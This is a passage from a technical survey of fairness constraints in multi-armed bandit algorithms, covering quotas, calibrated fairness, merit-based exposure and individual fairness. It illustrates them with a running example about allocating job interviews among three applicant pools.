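A stronger form gives each arm a probability of at least r_i of being chosen in every round. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this by mixing UCB with random choice. With three pools and 20 per cent quotas, the algorithm picks a pool at random with probability 0.6 and follows UCB otherwise. The quota holds in expectation from the start, but an arm can still fall short in a particular run. If pool C has a probability of exactly 0.2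 each day, it gets fewer than 20 of the first 100 interviews in about 46 per cent of runs.

The strongest form leaves nothing to luck. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, count the rounds N_i(t) that arm i has actually received by round t, and require for every arm and every t that

⌊r_i t⌋ − N_i(t) ≤ α

Here ⌊r_i t⌋ is the arm's quota so far, rounded down, and α is how many rounds the algorithm may fall behind. With α = 0, C must have had one interview by day 5, two by day 10, and so on.

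The simplest way to meet this form of the constraint is a fixed schedule. A second algorithm by Claure and colleagues divides time into blocks of 1/r rounds and reserves one round in each block for every arm. The firm would interview from A every Monday, from B every Tuesday and from C every Wednesday, and let UCB decide on Thursdays and Fridays. The schedule doesn't adjust to UCB's choices, so C still gets the next Wednesday even if UCB has just explored it on Thursday and Friday. The two mechanisms below instead track how many rounds each arm is still due.

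### Debts that grow while an arm waits

Li, Liu and Ji designed their algorithm for problems such as wireless scheduling, in which an access point picks up to m devices per round and some devices have no usable signal. An unavailable arm is "sleeping". The algorithm keeps a *virtual queue* for each arm, which is a number that records how much service it owes that arm. In each round it does the following:

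1. Add r_i to each arm's debt, subtract 1 if it chose that arm in the previous round, and set the debt to zero if the result is negative.
2. Compute each arm's upper confidence bound, capped at 1.
3. Score each available arm as its debt plus η times its bound, where η is a positive constant. (If some arms matter more than others, a known weight multiplies the bound.)
4. Choose the arms with the highest scores, up to m of them.

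The constant η sets how much reward counts relative to debt. Suppose the firm already has exact estimates for its three pools and η is 10. A then scores about 8 and C scores 3 plus its debt, so C gets no interviews until its debt reaches 5, which takes about 25 days at 0.2 a day. From then on C gets one interview in five, but it stays about five interviews behind permanently. With η = 1,000, C's debt must reach 500, so C gets its first interview after about 2,500 days, and after 10,000 days it has had only 15 per cent of them. Its share still approaches the 20 per cent required by the long-run constraint.

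Li, Liu and Ji compare their algorithm with the best policy that meets the quotas and knows the mean rewards. With N arms, they prove that its average regret per round against that policy is at most N/(2η) plus a learning term of order √(mN ln T / T). Only the learning term vanishes over time. A larger η reduces the other term but lengthens the wait before the quotas are met. If T is known in advance, setting η in proportion to √T makes their bounds on the regret and the shortfall per round both shrink towards zero as T grows.

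Li, Liu and Ji show the trade-off in a simulation with three arms, which have means of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and quotas of 50, 60 and 40 per cent. The algorithm may choose two arms in each of 20,000 rounds. An algorithm that ignored the quotas chose the worst arm in only about 40 per cent of the rounds, and its regret was negative because it earned more than any policy that obeys the quotas could. The algorithm with virtual queues met every quota by the end of the run for η between 1 and 1,000, but with η = 1,000 the worst arm was still below its quota after 10,000 rounds. They found 100 a good compromise. *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Sleeping Arms and Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2020) applies Thompson sampling to the same problem, and leaves open how to choose η for a given T so that the algorithm always meets the quotas.

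### Serving the arm that is furthest behind

FAIR-LEARN, the method of Patil and colleagues, has no exchange rate to tune. An arm's *deficit* is its quota so far minus the rounds it has received, r_i(t − 1) − N_i(t − 1) at the start of round t. The method has two steps:

1. If any arm's deficit is greater than α, choose the arm with the largest deficit.
2. Otherwise, let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose.

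With 20 per cent quotas and α = 0, no pool has a deficit on day 1, so the bandit algorithm chooses freely. If it picks A, both B and C have a deficit of 0.2 on day 2, and the firm interviews from B. On day 3 it interviews from C. The algorithm chooses freely again on days 4 to 6, and the firm interviews from B on day 7 and C on day 8. The pattern repeats every five days for as long as the algorithm prefers A.

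Patil and colleagues show that, for quotas below 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of arms, several arms never fall due at once and cause one to miss its deadline. They divide the deficits between α and α + 1 into k − 1 equal bands. In each round, the arm with the largest deficit is pulled and drops to the lowest band or below. Every other arm's deficit grows by less than one band's width, so it climbs at most one band. If a round starts with at most one arm in the top band, at most two in the top two bands and so on, it also ends that way. No arm therefore reaches a deficit of α + 1, as the guarantee requires.

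The argument does not depend on rewards, so it holds for any bandit algorithm in step 2, but it requires the limit on quotas. In a simulation with twelve arms, three of which had quotas of 30 per cent, FAIR-LEARN fell one round further behind than it should have. Patil and colleagues conjecture that it can never fall more than one extra round behind.

In another of their simulations, with quotas of 25, 30 and 20 per cent and only 200 rounds, FAIR-LEARN never fell behind the quotas, while the shortfall under the virtual queues kept growing. But guaranteeing an arm's total does not spread its rounds evenly over time. In a run with five arms and 1 per cent quotas, the second-best arm received only 9 rounds between round 5,000 and round 15,000, although a 1 per cent share of that period would be 100. The bandit algorithm had explored the arm heavily at the start, and FAIR-LEARN counted those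 early rounds towards the later quota. Virtual queues reset negative debts to zero, so they do not carry over this credit.

### Regret against two benchmarks

An algorithm that follows its quotas perfectly has a regret of 0.12 per round against the best arm, so the usual benchmark makes it look as if it never learns. Patil and colleagues therefore also measure *r-Regret*, the regret against the best policy that meets the quotas. For every worse arm, they count only the rounds beyond what its quota requires and multiply them by Δ_i, the arm's gap to the best mean:

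r-Regret = Σ Δ_i × (expected rounds given to arm i − max(0, ⌊r_i T⌋ − α))

This measure makes sense only for algorithms that meet the quotas, because breaking them can make it negative.

Patil and colleagues report four bounds for FAIR-LEARN with UCB in step 2. One is constant, one is logarithmic, one is of order √(T ln T) and one is linear in T, so they seem to contradict one another. The table applies the bounds to the three pools with 20 per cent quotas and α = 0.

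| Benchmark | Condition | Bound on regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that meets the quotas | T is large enough | (1 + π²/3) × sum of the gaps | 2.6, once T passes about 42,600 |
| Best policy that meets the quotas | any T | order ln T | about 890 at T = 10,000 |
| Best policy that meets the quotas | any T and any means | order √(T ln T) | still holds if B's mean is 0.799 |
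| Best arm | quotas exceed what UCB would explore anyway | proportional to T | about 0.12 × T |

The constant bound holds because the quotas eventually provide enough exploration. UCB needs at most about 8 ln T / Δ² rounds to tell a worse arm from the best one. A quota grows in proportion to T, so it eventually supplies more data than that, and the algorithm no longer needs to choose the arm beyond its quota. This happens after about 42,600 rounds for B and about 1,100 for C. Before then, the logarithmic bound applies. The √(T ln T) bound covers the worst case, because the constant bound takes effect arbitrarily late as B's mean approaches A's.

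Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) gave only the logarithmic bound in their first preprint. Their conference paper (2020) added the constant bound, and the 2021 journal version raised the limit on quotas from 1/k to 1/(k − 1). The research group's own summary, IISc's *How do we make stochastic bandits fair?*, gives logarithmic regret without naming a benchmark. The regret is logarithmic relative to the best policy that meets the quotas, but linear relative to the best arm whenever a worse arm has a fixed quota and α stays constant. The journal paper's theorem on this point assigns the linear term to the wrong set of arms, but its proof assigns it correctly.

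A larger α reduces the linear loss but weakens the guarantee. Patil and colleagues ran ten arms for a million rounds, with a quota of 5 per cent, or 50,000 rounds, for each arm. As α rose, regret against the best arm fell, and past a threshold it dropped to the logarithmic level of plain UCB. By their formula, the worst arm's quota stops adding to the regret only when α reaches about 39,000, which would let an arm miss 39,000 of its 50,000 rounds and leave it little protection.

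Quotas also stop a greedy algorithm from permanently settling on a worse arm, because the required rounds keep providing data about arms it has dropped. Patil and colleagues point out that any algorithm whose estimates converge on the true means eventually has constant regret against the best policy that meets the quotas.

### Contexts and changing rewards

When an arm's value depends on the context, a quota may leave the reward unchanged. Suppose half the firm's vacancies are in engineering and half in sales. Graduates succeed in 90 per cent of engineering interviews and 70 per cent of sales interviews, career changers in 60 and 80 per cent, and job-board applicants in 30 per cent of either. These figures average to the same means as before. The best unconstrained policy interviews graduates for engineering and career changers for sales, and finds 0.85 suitable candidates per interview.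 Career changers already get half the interviews, so their 20 per cent quota does not lower this rate. The quota for job-board applicants does, but the loss is smallest if the firm uses the whole quota for sales, where the gap to the best pool is smaller. The rate is then 0.75.

*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds such arrangements. The quota applies to each arm's probability averaged over contexts, in every round. The algorithm estimates each arm's past losses, dividing each observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm so that the losses of rarely chosen arms are not underestimated. It then picks the set of probabilities that meets the quotas and minimizes the estimated loss plus a penalty, which keeps the probabilities from becoming extreme too soon. Its regret against the best fixed set of probabilities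 that meets the quotas is at most of order √(TMK ln K) for M contexts and K arms, essentially the same as without quotas.

This bound holds however the losses arise, even if an adversary sets them. Chen and colleagues tested an adversarial case with two arms whose quality swapped each time the algorithm incurred no loss. Their algorithm averaged a reward of 0.496 per round, compared with 0.45 for UCB with quotas. Higher quotas improved UCB's reward because they left the adversary less predictable behaviour to exploit.

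The algorithm requires the frequency of each context. If it has to estimate these frequencies, Chen and colleagues relax the quota by the possible estimation error. The regret bound stays the same, and the average shortfall from the quota per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

### Guaranteed rewards and the search for the best arm

Some constraints, such as the one in *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit*, guarantee an arm a minimum amount of reward instead of a minimum number of rounds. If each pool must yield at least 0.1 suitable candidates per interview day, A needs 12.5 per cent of the interviews, B about 14 per cent and C a third. The worse an arm is, the more rounds it must get, and the firm's total falls to about 0.62 per interview. Such a guarantee also lacks the main convenience of a quota, because the algorithm must estimate the means to know how many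 rounds each arm needs. If C's mean were below 0.1, no number of interviews would be enough. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) extends these guarantees to several agents who all receive rewards from the same choices.

A firm may also want only to find out which pool is best, as quickly as possible, and have no interest in the reward it earns along the way. In *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* by Russo and Vannella (2024), the algorithm must name the best arm with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and each arm must have received its quota of the rounds by the time it stops. The number of rounds needed is proportional to

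min over w of max over a of (1/w_a + 1/w_best) / Δ_a²

where w is the share of rounds that each arm receives and the minimum covers only shares that meet the quotas. The hardest comparison sets the maximum. In the running example that is A against B, so without quotas the firm should divide almost all its interviews equally between those two and give C about 1 per cent. A 20 per cent quota leaves A and B with 40 per cent each, and the search takes about 24 per cent longer. The loss is a fixed factor this time, since the firm stops paying it once it has its answer.

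The factor can be much larger. Russo and Vannella show that it grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − s), where s is the sum of all the quotas, and that it can come close to this bound when the quotas favour the worse arms. In every round, their algorithm, F-TaS, recomputes the best permitted shares from its current estimates and samples accordingly, with a little extra exploration. As δ approaches zero, it needs no more rounds than the theoretical minimum.

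### How people respond to quotas

Claure and colleagues tested quotas on people with a version of the video game Tetris. Pairs of strangers recruited online played as a team, and in each of 30 turns the algorithm gave one of them control of seven falling pieces. The calendar version of UCB guaranteed each player 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the turns, with one quota per pair. After 282 people had played, Claure and colleagues compared the answers of the weaker players, those who finished with lower scores than their partners.

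The weaker players trusted the system more with a 33 per cent quota than with 25 per cent. Trust was also higher with a 50 per cent quota than with 25 per cent, but not significantly. The evidence is weak because the overall test statistic corresponds to a p-value of 0.045, although Claure and colleagues report 0.025. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the quotas, but within the 25 per cent group, the weaker players rated the fairness of their own share of turns at 3.97 out of 7, compared with 4.82 among the stronger players.

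Claure and colleagues expected higher quotas to lower the team's score, since they give more turns to the weaker player. They found no significant difference, and median scores were higher with higher quotas. The weaker players did worse per turn with a 25 per cent quota, perhaps because they tried less hard when they played less. If so, an arm's mean reward depends on how often the algorithm chooses it. The standard bandit model assumes it does not, so calculations based on that model would overstate the reward lost to a quota when the arms are people. The study cannot compare quotas with no quota, because Claure and colleagues left out a 0 per cent condition. In pilot games, UCB without a quota had explored so much that it divided the turns about as a 25 per cent quota did. A game of 30 turns is also weak evidence of how people would react after months of receiving only their minimum.

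Chen and colleagues ran a second study with a quiz about India and the United States. They paired one participant from each country, and the algorithm guaranteed each partner a third of the questions whether or not it took the topic into account. Participants answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly when it did and 49 per cent when it did not, and they rated the two versions about equally fair. The gain was largest in pairs whose members knew very different things, as expected from the engineering and sales example.

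### Entitlement and merit

A quota does not depend on how good an arm is. Pool C keeps its 20 per cent whether its mean is 0.3 or 0.03, and B, which is almost as good as A, is guaranteed no more than C. When C is due a round, FAIR-LEARN chooses it with certainty over two better pools, which meritocratic fairness forbids. Zhang and Wang object that a minimum share can also hide unfair treatment in rare contexts, since an arm can make up the missing rounds in other contexts.

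Patil and colleagues (2020) defend quotas as entitlements, appealing to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair rule is one people would accept without knowing their own talents or advantages. Such people might well want a guaranteed minimum. Their example is the US housing department's lawsuit against Facebook over discrimination in housing advertisements. If an algorithm learns that men click on an advertisement more than women do, a quota ensures that women still see it. Entitlements can also come from contracts. Li, Liu and Ji mention advertisers who pay a fixed fee for a minimum number of displays, and these advertisers are owed the displays even if nobody clicks.

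A guaranteed minimum share does not depend on accurate estimates. If marks are biased against pool B, a meritocratic algorithm will eventually favor other pools, but FAIR-LEARN will still give B a fifth of the interviews. An attacker who falsifies rewards also cannot push an arm below its quota. The quota guarantees only interviews, though, so a biased interviewer can still reject every candidate from B.

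The argument from entitlement holds only if an arm has a claim to a share. If the three arms were drugs, the same 20 per cent quota would give a fifth of all patients a drug that cures 30 per cent of them, long after the trial had identified one that cures 80 per cent. Even when the arms are people, the theory gives little guidance on how large the quota should be. Patil and colleagues (2020) argue that guaranteeing an arm more than an equal share would be unfair, but below that limit they leave the choice to whoever sets the quota. Fairness of exposure instead bases each arm's share on its merit. B would then get more than C, but the shares would again depend on the estimates.

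## Sharing rounds in proportion to merit

Pool B is seven-eighths as good as pool A, but neither rule so far gives it a share of rounds that reflects this. The meritocratic rule lets the firm drop B once it knows that A is better, and a fixed quota guarantees B no more than it guarantees C. *Calibrated fairness* and *fairness of exposure* both give every arm a lasting share that depends on its quality, but they measure quality differently.

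### As often as it would turn out best

In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017), Liu, Radanovic and colleagues object that the meritocratic rule lets a firm ignore a group even when many of its members are better than many in the favoured group. Calibrated fairness requires the probability of choosing an arm to equal the probability that its reward would be the highest, with ties broken at random.

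If one candidate from each pool could be interviewed every day, A's candidate would be suitable with probability 0.8. The other two would both fail with probability 0.21, exactly one would succeed with probability 0.58, and both would succeed with probability 0.21. With ties broken at random, a suitable candidate from A therefore wins with probability 0.21 + 0.58/2 + 0.21/3 = 0.57. A also wins a third of the 4.2 per cent of days on which all three fail, so its share is 0.8 × 0.57 + 0.014, or 47 per cent. B gets 38.5 per cent and C 14.5 per cent, and the firm finds 0.689 suitable candidates per interview.

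Calibrated fairness depends on how often an arm gives the highest reward, regardless of the margin. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Calibrated fairness gives the first arm 60% of the rounds and the second 40%. If the second arm gave 10 instead of 2, its mean would be four times the first arm's, but the split would stay the same. This would violate the meritocratic rule, because the worse arm would get more rounds. The conflict cannot arise when every reward is 0 or 1, because an arm with a higher mean then always has a higher chance of winning.

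Liu and colleagues also want *smooth fairness*, which requires arms with similar rewards to get similar probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold in every round for every pair of arms:

|p_t(i) − p_t(j)| ≤ ε₁ D(i, j) + ε₂

D is a distance between the two arms' reward distributions. The paper uses total variation, which for rewards of 0 or 1 is the difference between the means. With ε₁ = 2 and ε₂ = 0, the probabilities of choosing A and B may differ by at most 0.2, so the firm cannot always choose A. It could still choose B with a probability 20 percentage points higher than A's, which is why smooth fairness also needs calibration.

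### What Thompson sampling lacks

Thompson sampling goes by which arm's *mean* is likely to be the highest, so B's share falls towards zero as data accumulate. Calibrated fairness also has to reflect the luck of a single candidate, which no amount of data removes. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second draw:

1. Draw a possible mean for each arm from its beta distribution.
2. Simulate one reward for each arm, which is 1 with the probability drawn in step 1 and otherwise 0.
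3. Choose the arm with the highest simulated reward, breaking ties at random. Then record the real reward and update the counters.

The chance of simulating a 1 depends only on the average of an arm's beta distribution, so the extra draw removes the bonus that Thompson sampling gives to uncertain arms. The algorithm satisfies smooth fairness with ε₁ = 2 from the first round, but only relative to its beta distributions for the arms. Two pools with similar records get similar probabilities of being chosen even if their true means are far apart.

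A guarantee about true means requires choosing arms at random until each has been tried about (2D + 1)² ln(2/δ) / 2ε² times, where D is now the largest distance between any two arms and ε is the error the firm will tolerate. With D = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 1,060 interviews per pool, which would take nearly nine years. The guarantee is still loose, because it allows the probabilities of choosing A and B to differ by up to 0.4, while their calibrated shares differ by 0.085.

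No algorithm can be calibrated while it is still learning, so Liu and colleagues measure the *fairness regret*, which adds up over all T rounds how far each arm's probability falls short of its calibrated share. Random choice adds 0.188 of fairness regret per round in the example. A longer opening phase reduces the error in later rounds. For a target error ε, the opening phase adds regret proportional to 1/ε² and the remaining rounds add regret proportional to εT, so the best ε shrinks like T^(−1/3). The total is at most of order (kT)^(2/3) for k arms, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

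"Calibrated Fairness in Bandits" also covers *dueling bandits*, where the algorithm tries two arms and learns only which did better. In its model, each arm i has a quality v_i and beats arm j with probability v_i / (v_i + v_j). The chance that an arm beats all the others is then its quality divided by the sum of all the qualities. Calibrated shares match these chances, so they are proportional to quality.

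### Shares that follow a merit function

Fairness of exposure makes proportional shares the definition. Wang and colleagues let the designer choose a *merit function* f, which turns an arm's mean reward into a positive number and increases with it. Exactly one policy gives every arm a probability proportional to its merit:

π*(a) = f(μ_a) / Σ f(μ_b), where the sum runs over all arms b

If merit equals the mean, the total merit of the three pools is 1.8. A gets 0.8/1.8 of the interviews, or 44 per cent, B gets 39 per cent and C gets 17 per cent. The firm finds 0.678 suitable candidates per interview, almost the same as the 0.68 it would find with quotas of 20 per cent, but B's share is nearly twice as large as it would be with the quotas.

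No merit function reproduces calibrated fairness, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a special case of their definition. For two arms whose rewards are 0 or 1, calibrated fairness splits the rounds 65 to 35 when the means are 0.8 and 0.5, and also when they are 0.5 and 0.2. A merit function that gave both splits would have to divide the rounds about 78 to 22 between arms with means of 0.8 and 0.2, but calibrated fairness divides them 80 to 20.

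They track two kinds of regret. *Reward regret* is the reward π* would have earned minus the reward the algorithm's policy earned. Their version of *fairness regret* adds up, over all rounds and arms, the absolute difference between the probabilities that π* and the algorithm's policy give each arm. This counts both one arm's shortfall and another's surplus, so it is twice as large as under the earlier definition. A firm that always interviews from A has a reward regret of −0.122 per round, because it earns more than the fair policy, and a fairness regret of 1.11 per round out of a possible 2.

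Their first algorithm, FairX-UCB, works as follows:

1. Build a confidence interval for each arm.
2. Of all the combinations of means that lie within the intervals, find the one whose own fair policy would earn the most.
3. Draw an arm from that policy, record the reward and return to step 1.

Ordinary UCB uses the top of each arm's interval, but FairX-UCB can use the bottom for a weak arm. Suppose the intervals run from 0.7 to 0.9 for A, from 0.6 to 0.8 for B and from 0.2 to 0.4 for C. The combination that earns the most puts A and B at the top of their intervals and C at the bottom, because a low merit for C moves interviews to the better pools. C then gets 10.5 per cent of interviews instead of 17. Step 2 is also a difficult optimisation problem, which the experiments solve only approximately.

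FairX-TS avoids that problem. It draws a set of means from the current probability distributions and plays the fair policy for those means.

Ignoring logarithms, both algorithms have reward regret of order at most √(KT) for K arms and fairness regret of order at most L√(KT)/γ, where γ is the smallest merit an arm can have and L is the steepest slope of the merit function. The FairX-UCB bounds hold with high probability on every problem, while the FairX-TS bounds apply to the average regret over problems drawn from a normal distribution.

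Both bounds grow more slowly than the calibrated algorithm's (kT)^(2/3). Wang and colleagues attribute this to their looser requirement, which applies to the whole run rather than to each round. The fair policy also keeps playing every arm, so the algorithm continues to learn about all of them. In a contextual version, where the mean is a linear function of d features, the UCB algorithm's fairness regret is at most of order Ld√T/γ.

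In *Fairness and Privacy Guarantees in Federated Contextual Bandits*, Solanki, Jain and Gujar (2025) consider several agents that each learn merit-based shares. If each agent learns alone, total fairness regret grows in proportion to the number of agents, so they propose that the agents collaborate under a privacy guarantee.

### Merits that nobody can learn

The factor L/γ is unavoidable in some form. Wang and colleagues prove that if the smallest merit may be as low as 1/√T, or the slope as steep as √T, every algorithm has a fairness regret of at least 0.015T on some problem, so its average unfairness per round does not approach zero as T grows.

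Tiny merits are a problem because shares depend on the ratios between merits. Suppose merit equals the mean, two arms have means of 0.01 and 0.02, and rewards vary by about 1 from round to round. The fair shares are one third and two thirds, but with that much noise the algorithm needs around 10,000 rounds to detect which arm should get the larger share. Merit equal to the mean therefore meets the condition only if no arm's mean can come close to zero.

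A steep merit function causes the same problem anywhere on the scale. If merit jumped from 1 to 2 as a pool's mean rose from 0.70 to 0.71, the firm would have to estimate B's mean to within 0.01 before it could share interviews fairly.

### Tests on yeast and news

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on data from 2,417 yeast genes, each belonging to one or more of 14 classes. The classes were the arms, and choosing a class gave a reward of 1 if a randomly drawn gene belonged to it. The merit function was e^(cμ), which becomes steeper as c increases. With c = 4, ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling were already neglecting many arms after 2,000 rounds. After two million rounds, they chose one class almost every time, even though another was only slightly worse. Both fair algorithms came close to the ideal shares.

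With c = 10, the reward regret was far below the worst-case bounds. FairX-UCB did especially well on reward, partly because it broke the fairness rule more than FairX-TS. A simple rule that plays the fair policy for the current averages and occasionally chooses at random also did surprisingly well.

The fairness bound gives no useful guarantee for these runs. If means can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, L/γ for this function is c × e^c, or about 220,000 when c is 10. Ignoring constants, the bound exceeds the largest possible fairness regret for roughly the first 170 billion rounds. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method works with steep merit functions.

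A second test used click logs from a Yahoo! news page, which had shown articles at random and recorded about 4.6 million events a day. The reward regret of the three fair algorithms soon levelled off, but their fairness regret did not settle in the same way, because readers' interests changed over time. These tests show that the algorithms reach their target shares, but not whether authors or musicians would consider those shares fair.

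### When only a group's result is visible

Exact proportionality can be impossible when an algorithm picks several arms at once. Suppose the firm interviews from two of three pools each day, and merit is 0.8 for pool A and 0.1 for each of the others. A's proportional share is 1.6 interviews a day, but the firm can interview from it only once a day. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) notes this problem for arms whose condition changes even when they aren't chosen. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (2024) also studies selecting several arms in proportion to merit, and allows results to arrive after any delay.

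An arm's merit is hard to define when the algorithm sees only a group's total reward. For example, a company might give a product to ten people in a social network and learn only how many others heard about it. Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026), in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, define an arm's merit as the average amount it adds to the total when it joins a group. The average is over random groups of K arms that include it, with the arms added one at a time in random order.

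Suppose the firm interviews from two different pools a day and wants at least one suitable candidate. Pool A alone succeeds with probability 0.8. Adding it after B raises the probability by 0.24, and after C by 0.56. A comes first half the time and after B or C a quarter of the time each, so its merit is 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.51 for B and 0.19 for C, so A, B and C should take part on 93, 78 and 29 per cent of days. C would take part on 33 per cent of days if merit equalled the mean, but it gets less here because its successes often duplicate another pool's.

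Learning is slower under these conditions. Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee fairness regret below the order of T^(2/3), and they give one that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses two problems that differ only in the value of one group of arms, by Δ. To tell them apart, an algorithm must choose that group about 1/Δ² times, and each of those rounds is unfair. Otherwise it may keep playing the wrong shares, which adds about Δ to the fairness regret each round. Over T rounds, these two sources of regret are equal when Δ is about T^(−1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3).

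The experiments used 20 simulated arms and part of a Facebook network with 534 people, in runs of up to 100 million rounds. The algorithm's fairness regret grew roughly as T^(2/3), as the theory predicts, while a quota algorithm's grew in proportion to T. The quotas were random numbers unrelated to merit, so the comparison mainly shows that quotas do not produce shares proportional to merit. One run of the exact algorithm with the 20 simulated arms took about 21 hours. A faster approximation gave nearly the same results, but the proof does not cover it.

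### Diminishing returns

Another way to obtain graded shares is to maximise a total in which each further success for the same arm counts for less. *α-Fair Contextual Bandits* (Chaudhary and Sinha, 2023) maximises the sum over arms of R^(1−α)/(1−α), where R is the reward an arm has accumulated and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is ordinary total reward, and larger values of α favour arms that have accumulated little reward.

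When the means are fixed and there are no contexts, the best shares are proportional to μ^((1−α)/α), so choosing α amounts to choosing a merit function. At α = 0.5, merit equals the mean, and the three pools get 44, 39 and 17 per cent of the rounds. At α = 0.9, they get 35, 34 and 31 per cent.

The same family extends beyond that range, as Reuel and Ma explain in their survey. At α = 1 it becomes proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the arms' rewards (their Nash welfare) and here gives each pool a third of the interviews. As α tends to infinity, it maximises the reward of the worst-off arm. C would then get 55 per cent of the interviews, because it needs the most interviews to match the other pools' rewards.

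*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the α-fair objective to train several agents with different policies. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) uses max-min fairness, the limit of the α-fair family as α goes to infinity, to divide items among agents when the algorithm observes an item's value only for the agent who receives it.

Chaudhary and Sinha divide each new reward by R^α, where R is the arm's accumulated reward, before passing it to an ordinary bandit algorithm. With α = 0.9, a success for an arm that has accumulated 100 counts about eight times as much as a success for one that has accumulated 1,000. Each context has its own copy of the algorithm, but the copies share the accumulated totals. An adversary may choose the rewards, and an earlier theorem shows that no algorithm can then achieve sublinear regret against the best fixed policy, even if it sees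 every arm's outcome. The paper therefore proves a weaker guarantee, that over a long run the algorithm achieves at least about 69 per cent of that policy's α-fair total for any α, and 79 per cent for α = 0.9.

When rewards are random draws, earlier algorithms achieve regret of order √T without this discount. Chen et al. (2025), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, prove a regret bound of order √T ln T for a similar objective with diminishing returns and added fairness constraints.

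Chaudhary and Sinha tested their method on 5,000 film ratings, with 33 users as contexts and 19 genres as arms. A recommended genre earned 1 if it fitted the film and 0.2 if it did not. With α = 0.9, the method ended with a higher α-fair total and more even rewards across genres than the baselines. The only baseline under bandit feedback ignored the contexts and maximised plain reward, so it was easy to beat on these measures. The 0.2 for a wrong genre, which the proof requires, also evens out the totals, because a genre gains something every time the algorithm picks it.

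### Who chooses the merit function

These algorithms take the merit function as an input, and the data don't indicate which function to use. The table shows how different choices affect the three pools.

| Rule | A | B | C | Suitable candidates per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merit for all | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.600 |
| Merit = mean | 44.4% | 38.9% | 16.7% | 0.678 |
| Calibrated fairness | 47.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% | 0.689 |
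| Merit = e^(4μ) | 55.4% | 37.1% | 7.5% | 0.725 |
| Merit = e^(10μ) | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 0.771 |
| Best arm only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.800 |

Every row except the calibrated one applies fairness of exposure with some merit function, or is a limiting case of it. A platform could choose a very steep function, lose little revenue and still say that exposure follows merit. Wang and colleagues present the choice of function as a way to tailor the rule to each application. In practice the platform would choose, and the musicians whose exposure depends on that choice would by default have no say.

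The scale used to record rewards also affects the shares. If the firm recorded 2 for a suitable candidate and 1 for an unsuitable one, the means would be 1.8, 1.7 and 1.3. With merit equal to the mean, C's share would rise from 17 to 27 per cent, although nothing about the candidates had changed. The change of scale does not affect calibrated fairness, which depends only on which reward is highest.

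The result also depends on how the firm divides applicants into arms. If it split the job board into ten equally weak channels, they would together receive two thirds of the interviews, and the firm would find only 0.45 suitable candidates per interview. A creator could exploit this by publishing the same work under several names.

Biased marks would also distort the shares, though less than under the meritocratic rule. If they lowered B's recorded mean from 0.7 to 0.5, B's share would fall from 39 to 31 per cent. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem on content platforms, where a creator's past audience affects future recommendations. In its simulations, comparing new items in ordered pairs greatly increased the chance of a fair outcome for creators and kept users satisfied. On film-rating data, the benefit shrank as the existing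 bias grew stronger.

Some proposals avoid a merit function. Equality of exposure, described in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), gives every group of creators the same total exposure whatever its click rate. Others try to learn how to weigh competing fairness measures. Zhou et al. (2026), in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*, assume that the right weights are not known in advance and may change over time. Their algorithm learns the weights from feedback, so whoever supplies the feedback influences what counts as fair.

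## Treating similar people similarly

Rules that tie an arm's share to its merit read merit off the recorded rewards, so whoever defines the reward also settles who deserves what. *Similarity fairness*, also called individual fairness, takes its standard from outside the learning problem. It requires that people who are alike in the respects that matter for a decision get nearly the same chance of a favourable one. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) for classifiers that judge a whole batch of people at once. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, restate it as a condition on every pair of people x and x′:

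|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here p(x) is the probability of a favourable decision for x, d is a distance between people, and L limits how quickly that probability may change with distance. Mathematicians call a rule with this limit *Lipschitz*.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 on income and on repayment record, and makes a profit on average when the two scores add up to more than 1. Ana scores 0.52 and 0.50, and Ben scores 0.50 and 0.48. A bank that only wants profit always approves Ana and refuses Ben. Let the distance between them be the sum of the differences in the two scores, which is 0.04, and let L be 2. Their approval probabilities may then differ by at most 0.08. The bank may approve Ana with probability 0.54 and Ben with probability 0.46, or approve both, or refuse both. It may even give Ben the higher probability, because the condition, like smooth fairness,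 limits only the size of the gap.

The condition depends on a good measure of distance, which somebody has to supply before the bank starts lending. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to stay open to public debate. Gupta and Kamble point out that a bank could always compute some distance from the attributes it holds, but that it is unclear which attributes should count and how much. Even a postcode or a taste in music can be a proxy for membership of a protected group.

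### Learning the distance from complaints

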